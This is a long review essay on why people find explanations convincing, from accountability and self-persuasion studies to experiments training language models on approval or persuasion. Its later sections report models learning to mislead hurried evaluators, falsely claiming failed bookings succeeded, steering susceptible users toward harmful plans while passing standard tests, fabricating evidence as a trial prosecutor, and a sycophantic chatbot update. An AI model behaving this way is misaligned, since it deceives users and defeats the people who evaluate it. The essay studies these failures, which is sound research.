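Needing a reason can also change what people choose. Suppose a garage sells a cheap tyre that lasts 20,000 miles and a more expensive one that lasts 40,000. It then adds a third that also lasts 40,000 miles but costs even more. Nobody should want the third tyre, but adding options like this can make people more likely to buy the second. Researchers call this the attraction effect. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson proposed that it happens because the extra option gives people a reason to choose the second tyre, which lasts as long as the third and costs less. He found that both this effect and a preference for middle options, which are easy to defend as a compromise, tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others.

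Mercier and Sperber treat such findings as evidence that reasoning steers people towards decisions they can justify, even when these are not the best ones. But the attraction effect is narrower than it first seemed. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it mostly disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of comparing numbers. This limits how far Simonson's result applies to everyday shopping. It also roughly fits the idea that the effect depends on having a neat reason to give, since such reasons are easier to find in numbers than in tastes.

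### Who is going to ask

The experiments most relevant to approval vary the audience. Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. The answer depends largely on what people know about the audience and whether they have already made up their minds:

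- If people know what the audience thinks and have not yet committed themselves, they tend to move towards the audience's view.
- If they don't know what the audience thinks, they tend to consider more sides of the question and look for flaws in their own thinking.
- If they have already committed themselves, they put most of their effort into defending what they said or did.

In an experiment published in 1989 by Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, participants gave their opinions on political issues. Some expected to justify them to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose politics they didn't know. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated opinions to match. Those who didn't know produced more complex thoughts about the issues, unless they had already put their opinions on record. In that case, they became more rigid and defensive.

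Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people are most likely to be self-critical when they learn, before forming a judgement, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask, and more concerned with how people reach their judgements than with the outcome. Even careful thought doesn't always help. In another experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, people predicted students' grades from a mixture of useful and useless facts. Those who expected to justify their predictions let the useless facts influence them more, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account.

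Studies of people at work have found similar effects. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) mentions research linking accountability to more age stereotyping. When critics blamed American intelligence agencies for missing the September 11 attacks and misjudging Iraq's weapons, many called for more accountability. The chapter on accountability in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warned that it was "no panacea" and recommended controlled trials first.

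Approval training looks more like the conditions that lead people to conform than those that lead them to criticize their own thinking, since it teaches a model what its raters like and usually rewards the answer, not how the model reached it. A model asked to explain an answer it has already given is also in much the same position as a person who has publicly stated a view. The comparison is loose, because people may conform to avoid embarrassment, and a model may have no such motive.

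### Coming to believe one's own case

A speaker who shifts towards the audience's view may be pretending to agree. Researchers who study self-persuasion test whether people come to believe what they are rewarded for arguing.

In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task had been enjoyable. Those paid one dollar later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than unpaid students did, on a scale from −5 to 5. Those paid twenty dollars rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. Festinger argued that people who lie for very little money need another way to make sense of the lie, so they change their minds about the task.

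A large replication published in 2024 casts doubt on this explanation. Nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories took part, and most of them wrote essays against their own opinions. Festinger's theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those who felt they had no choice, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Both groups did end up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote about something neutral, so arguing for a position seems to change people's opinions even if Festinger's explanation is wrong.

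In 2017, Megan Smith, Robert Trivers and William von Hippel studied how people persuade themselves. Participants watched videos of a man behaving well or badly and then wrote about him. Some could earn a bonus by convincing readers that he was likeable, and others by convincing them that he was not. Participants could stop watching whenever they wanted, and they tended to stop sooner when the first videos suited their case. They also came to believe what they had set out to argue. Those who believed it more tended to write more persuasive essays, but this correlation doesn't prove that believing the case made the essays better.

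Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters and 19 motions at four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign debaters to sides at random. Debaters learned their motion and side, prepared for 15 minutes and filled in a survey just before they spoke. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one question asked how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers improved the debaters' chances of winning a cash prize, so they had a reason to say what they really believed.

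Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that helped its case. Each group also became more confident that its side would win the debates in other rooms, which created a gap of 6 points between the groups. The debaters' side had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities before the debate.

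Hearing the other side for an hour did little to bring the debaters' views back together. The gap in beliefs about the facts narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence widened to about 8. The debaters reported more arguments for the other side than before, so they had been listening. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no significant difference. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident about their side. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that opponents will correct each other by arguing, although these debaters had no need to agree and were trying to impress a judge.

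The effects are also modest. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate them at about 21% of the average effect in laboratory studies. The laboratory effects may be larger because those studies picked unusually divisive topics and because journals were less willing to publish weak results. In a well-known study from 1995, pairs of people negotiated over a legal case, and they disagreed more about a fair settlement if they had learned their sides before reading the evidence. A later replication found an effect about half as large.

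Money can influence people's beliefs even when they aren't debating. In one experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues cite, people advised others on investments. Those paid a commission to recommend one option were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. The sample was only 99 people, but the advisers had their own money at stake, so they probably weren't just pretending to prefer that option.

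### What the experiments can say about function

These experiments randomly assign people to explain or not, or to explain to one audience or another. That makes them good evidence of what explaining does to people now, but much weaker evidence of why the ability to explain evolved. Most participants were students or online workers who explained because an experimenter told them to. A benefit that appears when a teacher prompts a child to explain may have been rare in the conditions in which human reasoning evolved.

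Each theory can also explain the results used to support the other. If people evolved to give reasons because they had to convince others, a student who explains the circulatory system to herself might learn more because she anticipates what a listener would ask. If people evolved to explain because it helped them find causes, the shoppers' talk about the knit could be a plausible guess, produced by a capacity for finding causes that had no access to the real one.

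Self-persuasion is open to the same dispute. Trivers and von Hippel think people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side received higher scores, which fits this view. But Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters had thought of more arguments for their own side, and that this partly accounted for the shift in their beliefs. Anyone who spends 15 minutes collecting reasons for one conclusion, and then forgets how one-sided the search was, will become too confident in it, and that could happen even if natural selection never favoured self-deception.

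## Experiments on people who judge explanations

Approval training rewards a model for whatever its evaluators like, so its effect on explanations depends on which explanations people accept. In some experiments, people preferred explanations for their jargon, their length or their fit with a few facts. In others, people gave up their own wrong answers soon after hearing a correct one explained. Much of the difference comes from what the listeners could check.

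### How well people think they understand

People judging an explanation of how something works need to know how well they already understand it, and they tend to overestimate this. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

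Part of the drop may come from the wording. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions. A person who says she understands zips may mean only that she can do one up. But if she didn't notice the difference, she would still be a poor judge of an explanation of the mechanism.

Trying to explain how a zip works would show someone what they don't know about it, but people rating a language model's answer usually just read it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, because people tend to feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

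### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether people would like an explanation more if it mentioned the brain. One of their 18 items was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. The remark sounds scientific but doesn't help explain the mistake.

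Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding neuroscience to the bad explanations made novices and students like them more, but not experts. Experts also found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

Later studies of this "seductive allure" effect have had mixed results. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate it, and a similar effect of brain images, had failed. In their own experiments, people found a neuroscience study sound if its result suited their beliefs and criticized the same study if it didn't. But a later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found a mild effect among laypeople.

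*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports two further tests. Over about 15 years, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the average ratings.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
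|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad (restates the finding) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

For these students, adding neuroscience made the good explanation seem worse and barely improved the bad one. The researchers then ran an online study in which 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors, rated explanations of all 18 findings. Neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, but this effect shrank as expertise increased. Experts rated bad explanations lower when the explanations included neuroscience.

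A more worrying result, largely unrelated to neuroscience, is that the online participants gave bad explanations, which explained nothing, an average rating of 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 0.89. Experts were not significantly better than other people at telling the two apart, and some experts gave bad explanations a 2 or 3. A rater with relevant training may therefore see through jargon but still reward a circular answer. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that make explanations more appealing without making them more accurate: greater length, more causes and empty labels for the thing explained.

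### Satisfaction and learning

People's satisfaction with an explanation matches how much they think they have learned more closely than how much they have actually learned. In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) found that scores on a multiple-choice test predicted neither satisfaction nor perceived learning, but the test had only four questions and some people may have already known the answers. When 320 people wrote down explanations from memory, they remembered the satisfying ones slightly better. Explanations recalled one standard deviation more accurately than average were about an eighth of a standard deviation more satisfying.

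Liquin and Lombrozo also found an explanation for the seductive allure effect, which is people's preference for explanations that include irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as neuroscience. The preference arose because people thought they had learned more from these explanations, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for perceived learning. The readers were apparently trying to reward informative explanations but couldn't tell which ones were informative.

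Even a perfect match between satisfaction and learning would not have shown that people prefer the truth. The tests measured whether people had taken in what the explanation said, and someone can remember a false explanation perfectly. People became less curious about a question after reading the answer, but those who found the answer more satisfying did not lose more of their curiosity. This is mildly reassuring because it does not support the worry that a satisfying explanation, true or not, stops people looking for a better one.

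### Advisers who gain by misleading

None of these explanations came from someone with a reason to mislead. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) gave some participants such a reason, to test the theory that listeners adopt whichever explanation makes the known facts most probable.

In each round, an adviser and an investor saw the same ten-year record of an imaginary company, with each year marked as a success or a failure. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once in those ten years and that its chance of success was constant under each one. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser, who was free to lie, sent the investor a message that gave the chance of success under each chief executive and the year of the change. The investor's pay depended only on the current chance, so the rest of the message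 served to explain the record.

A third of the advisers did best if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew this but didn't know which kind of adviser they had. Their own chance of winning a £3.75 bonus was

$$P(\text{bonus}) = 1 - (\text{estimate} - \text{truth})^2$$

An investor who was wrong by 15 percentage points therefore lowered his chance of winning by only about 2 points, worth roughly 8 pence. Investors' stakes were more like those of paid raters than those of people investing their savings.

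In an example from the paper, the company succeeds once in the first three years, three times in the next three and twice in the last four. The change actually came after year six, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants the investor's estimate to be high says that the change came after year three and that the chance rose from 33% to 72%. This moves three good years from the old chief executive to the new one. The probability of this record is 0.0014 under the true account and 0.0022 under the false one, so the false account fits about 1.6 times better. The investor has no other evidence to check it against.

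Barron and Fries ran two main versions of the experiment, each with 180 advisers and 180 investors who played ten rounds. In one version, the advisers knew the true chances and the year of the change. Compared with advisers paid for accuracy, those who wanted high estimates raised them by 5.1 percentage points, and those who wanted low estimates reduced them by 6.4. In the other version, the advisers had only the same information as the investors, and the investors knew this. Advisers still raised estimates by 4.0 points or reduced them by 5.6. Investors in this version might reasonably have thought that an adviser was better at interpreting the data, but they had no reason to think the adviser had more of it.

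### How much the fit mattered

To test whether fit itself persuades people, Barron and Fries added a computerised adviser that always gave the correct chance of success under the current chief executive. It supported this figure sometimes with the best-fitting account of the earlier years and sometimes with a random one. Investors then chose between its message and a human's without knowing which was which. They were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message when the computer gave the best-fitting account than when it gave a random one. The computer's claim about the current chief executive was the same in both cases, so its account of the earlier years must have caused the difference.

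The human advisers seemed to expect this. Those who exaggerated the current chief executive's chances also played down the previous one's, which made their accounts fit the record better. When advisers could see that the rival account fit well, they sent better-fitting accounts and exaggerated less. So competition improved the advice somewhat, although in theory two persuaders with opposite aims can leave a listener knowing nothing.

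In one round the computer sent the complete truth, and investors chose the human's message 49% of the time. They were no better than chance at picking out the true account. Some of the humans were trying to be accurate, so this doesn't mean that lies did as well as the truth.

Much besides fit influenced investors. Barron and Fries scored each account's fit from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible. They estimate that raising an account's score by 0.1 made investors only about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it.

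In another version, some investors saw the whole message and others saw only the claim about the current chief executive. On average, adding the explanation didn't make the claim more persuasive. The best-fitting explanations brought investors less than one point closer to the adviser's claim, while the worst-fitting ones left them about three points further away. This suggests that explaining is risky for the speaker, because it gives listeners something to check. Listeners do seem to check it, but in this experiment a lie could pass as easily as the truth.

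### Does it help to know the adviser's motive?

Telling investors what their adviser stood to gain made them more suspicious and reduced the influence of advisers who wanted high or low estimates, but it did not make the investors' estimates more accurate on average. About 30% of these advisers' messages were true, and investors who knew the motive still couldn't tell whether a particular message was a lie. Knowing the motive reduced investors' error by about 1.6 points when the adviser was lying. It seems to have increased their error by about 2.4 points when the adviser was honest, though that increase could be due to chance.

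Two other protections also failed. In one, investors worked out their own explanation before hearing the adviser's. In the other, advisers knew the truth but couldn't see the record, which made it harder for them to fit a story to it. The typical error with a self-interested adviser stayed at about 15 points.

Disclosure may work better when the adviser has no information the investor lacks, because the investor then loses little by ignoring the advice. *Narrative Persuasion 3*, a follow-up registered in 2025, tests this idea and the effect of explicitly warning investors that advisers may bias their messages.

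An explanation can also keep influencing people after they learn it is false. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) paid people for accurate beliefs and compared the effects of false numbers and false stories. The stories had a substantial effect on people's beliefs, while the numbers had little or none. This is a problem for any plan to show users a convincing explanation first and correct it later.

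### Explanations written by AI

Experiments with text from language models have found similar weaknesses. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

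Valdemar Danry and colleagues studied explanations meant to mislead. In an experiment published in 2025, 589 people each judged 20 news headlines with the help of an AI system, which sometimes only labelled the headline true or false and sometimes also explained why. False labels misled people more when a deceptive explanation came with them. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. But readers can check an explanation's logic without knowing anything about the news, and people found logically invalid explanations less credible and were misled less by them.

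*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) asked more than 200 people how much they trusted AI answers. Some answers were correct and had ordinary explanations, while others were wrong and had explanations designed to keep people's trust. People reported nearly the same trust in both. Most said they relied on the explanation itself rather than on what they knew about the subject or the AI.

The wrong answers were most convincing on harder questions and in subjects that depend on facts, such as medicine and business. They were less convincing in mathematics and law, where more of the argument is in the answer itself. Younger people, people with less education and people who already trusted AI were the most easily misled. Participants' trust fell gradually, but only when they kept noticing errors, and it recovered after a run of good answers.

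### Persuading people with facts

The largest study of persuasion by language models found that facts, or claims that look like facts, persuade people best. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

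Models persuaded people more when told to focus on facts and evidence than when told to use psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values. Whatever their instructions, models tended to be more persuasive when they gave more information. Tailoring the message to the individual had only a small effect.

Further training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions could make it up to 27% more persuasive. In one effective method, the model wrote several replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Developers use reward models in much the same way, except that a reward model scores replies for approval instead of persuasiveness.

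The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. It may have started to run out of claims it could make reliably.

The psychologist Tom Stafford nevertheless finds the study reassuring. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he argues that models have no special power over people's minds, because they persuade as people do, by offering evidence and arguments. He cites another study, by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in which models discussed elections with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models relied mostly on evidence and politeness, and they changed voters' views a little, which suggests that voters were still willing to listen to the other side in a bitter campaign.

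Stafford also notes that false claims gave the models no advantage. In Hackenburg's study, less accurate conversations were not more persuasive, and telling a model to persuade people regardless of the truth did not help. Persuasiveness and inaccuracy rose together because the same methods increased both. If lies had worked better than the truth, training a model to persuade would have directly rewarded lying.

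But the same result means that people gave the models little or no penalty for being wrong. Rewarding a model for persuading them would train it to make more claims without training it to make sure they were true. Stafford compares this to bullshit in the philosophical sense, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

He expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, and he points out that anyone a model persuades will also hear from the other side. Both claims are plausible in an election, with journalists, fact-checkers and rival campaigns. They are less plausible when someone asks a chatbot why her boiler makes a noise, because nobody is arguing for a different answer.

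### When the truth wins

People do much better on problems with demonstrable solutions when they can argue about them. A well-known example is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

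David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the selection task to 143 students in a 1998 study, *Collaborative reasoning*. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% got it right. The others worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups got it right. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups did better because their members reasoned together, not because they gave in to pressure or copied one another.

The groups might still have followed whoever sounded most confident. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested this in 2014 with similar problems. They gave people written arguments against their answers, with nothing to show how confident the writer was. Many people switched to the right answer when they read a good argument for it, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In group discussions, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even when someone else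 was more confident. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply accept whatever sounds good.

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis had described when this should happen in a 1986 paper on groups solving mathematical problems. On such problems, one member with the right answer was usually enough for the group to adopt it, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins". Laughlin and Ellis said that an answer is demonstrable if four conditions hold:

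1. The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member with the correct solution has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it to the others.

On matters of taste or judgement, where there may be no agreed system, groups tend to go with the majority. General knowledge falls in between. A lone member who knows what an obscure word means can't prove it by argument, and often needs a second member to back her up.

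These conditions explain many of the failures described above. Barron and Fries's investors knew what they had to estimate, but ten results were too few to show which account was true, so the second condition was not met. People reading a medical explanation from an AI may not know enough to recognise a correct one, as the third condition requires.

Väth's participants gave circular explanations positive ratings on average, even though anyone can spot the circularity by rereading. They were reading alone, with nobody to point out the flaw and little reason to look for it. The students in Moshman and Geil's groups had to agree on one answer, so each had to deal with the others' objections. Listeners therefore seem most likely to favour the truth when they can check what they hear, have a reason to check it, and hear from someone who disagrees.

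Raters of language models are sometimes in this position, such as when they can run a program to test an explanation of why it crashed. Comparing two answers can also help, because one may reveal a mistake in the other. But neither model replies to the other, so a rater who prefers the wrong answer won't hear an objection. The fourth condition also becomes harder to meet as models improve. A model may find a true explanation that takes an hour to demonstrate, but if the rater has only five minutes, a simpler false one could score higher.

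## Experiments that train language models on approval or persuasion

If hurried raters sometimes prefer wrong answers that sound right, training a model on their ratings should make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test of this prediction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training small models on two tasks and then asking people to judge the models' outputs.

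On the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question about it, picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. On the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were right because several people with no time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass.

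Automatic scores replaced human ratings during training. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers observed that people usually checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude score's correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63), and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

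### Approval without accuracy

Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer and the passage in front of them. A typical passage was nearly 4,000 words long, so they could not read it all. Ten students of computing or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program and the ability to run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an output came from a model before or after training.

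| Task and source of reward | Rise in outputs people approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

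Training barely changed how often the outputs were right, but evaluators approved more of them. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes whichever model had written the answer and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

After training, the model's mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often cited irrelevant evidence, or began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence looked relevant. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. Its programs were also more tangled. On one problem, the original model's program passed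 58% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, but 27% of the official tests.

These outputs are arguments more than explanations, and Wen and colleagues checked whether the answers were correct, but not the reasoning. When they trained models on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. But on the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say that they were unsure. Training had rewarded only correct answers, so the arguments for them had not improved.

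### The evaluator that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary RLHF. At first they reproduced its pattern on the reading task, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

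The reason was in the code, which gave the reward model the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model was given only the opening, about a tenth of a typical story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. So the language model usually had to guess, and because the reward model could not distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, training could only improve how the argument sounded.

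Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version that used general preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. They also told the reward model which quotations were genuine. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training.

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately used a blind reward model to imitate the flawed supervision of people who have too little time to check a long article. They still regard the deception as unintended because they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or trained them on examples of deception. They defended the shortened stories by saying that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

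This reply has some force, but even hurried human judges had the passage and could look up a quotation, while the reward model had no text to check. The critics also object that the paper never mentions the design. One of Wen and colleagues' appendices does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, although that model saw part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out that only the reward model was denied the story.

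The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups, did not repeat the human study and changed several things at once. When they kept the new model and instructions but hid the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information entirely explains the original pattern. A model that stayed at chance might also have become more convincing, and only a human study could have shown this. On the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not expect this to account for most of the effect on that task, and they did not retrain those models.

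The two sides disagree about what counts as normal training, but their results are compatible. When the evaluator could not check the answers, training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. When the evaluator could read the story, accuracy rose by 23 points, even though the reward model had learned from general preferences rather than judgments of correctness. One would expect both results from the covariance theorem, since training spreads whatever tends to earn more reward. The human results are also still valid as a measurement. Models trained to satisfy an evaluator that had never seen the story also fooled people who had the story but only three minutes to use it.

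### Ratings from users

Evaluators may also reward a falsehood because they like it. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that chatbots tended to confirm what their users believed. They found some evidence that RLHF contributed to this, and that people sometimes favour answers that support their own views. It remained unclear how much of the tendency came from RLHF and how much from the human writing that models are trained on first.

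Paid raters are at least told to look for mistakes, whereas ordinary users just press thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers have become interested in training on users' ratings because they cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what such ratings could teach a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Micah Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment, in which he and his co-authors accept that training on users' ratings can lead models to mislead people.

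The researchers trained a small Llama model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or theft. The model had already gone through safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but the new behaviors appeared within a few rounds.

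Many real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse, so the researchers ran versions in which only some users did. The background to each conversation hinted at the user's character, describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could also identify them from other details when the background did not call them gullible.

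A human simulator would likely change its answer to suit the listener, but a model could also do this by learning to link certain cues to certain replies, without predicting what anyone would think.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to improve its behaviour towards susceptible users. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch.

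Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot reason in a private scratchpad before replying. In the scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation, although they had not trained this reasoning. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and suggest that the model may have carried over the justifications it had learned to give users.

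The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers set them up to be pleased by bad answers. It therefore shows that a model can learn to find susceptible users through training if they exist, but not how many there are. Paid raters should be harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share.

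### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A few months later, ratings from real users seem to have had a similar effect on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

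OpenAI had added a reward to GPT-4o's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased the sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

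OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, largely because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

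The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had added to the training. If users like being agreed with, a model trained to agree with them will do well in such a trial. The expert testers did better at catching it, perhaps because they were judging something other than how much they enjoyed the answers.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. So the case is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the ratings. But it involved real users, and the fault appeared in a system that professionals had tested before release.

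### Training a model to win over a juror

A reward for persuasion depends on what an answer leads people to think, rather than on whether they approve of it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade in a game based on trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

The model plays a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another language model plays the juror. The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror replies and gives a probability that it would convict. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability over the game, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because the prosecutor is supposed to use only the listed evidence, the researchers could count its fabrications,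 meaning claims of evidence not based on the list.

Before training, the smaller of the two main models, playing the prosecutor, raised the stubborn juror's probability by 49 percentage points, and the larger one raised it by 37. After 100 rounds of training, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two games they had not trained on, in which they sold a house or gave nutrition advice.

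The trained prosecutors used false information in nearly every game against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one. The stubborn juror started with a low opinion of the case, which gave the prosecutor more to gain from strong claims but did not make false ones any riskier. This result need not contradict the idea that demanding listeners make speakers more truthful, because a listener can be hard to convince without checking anything.

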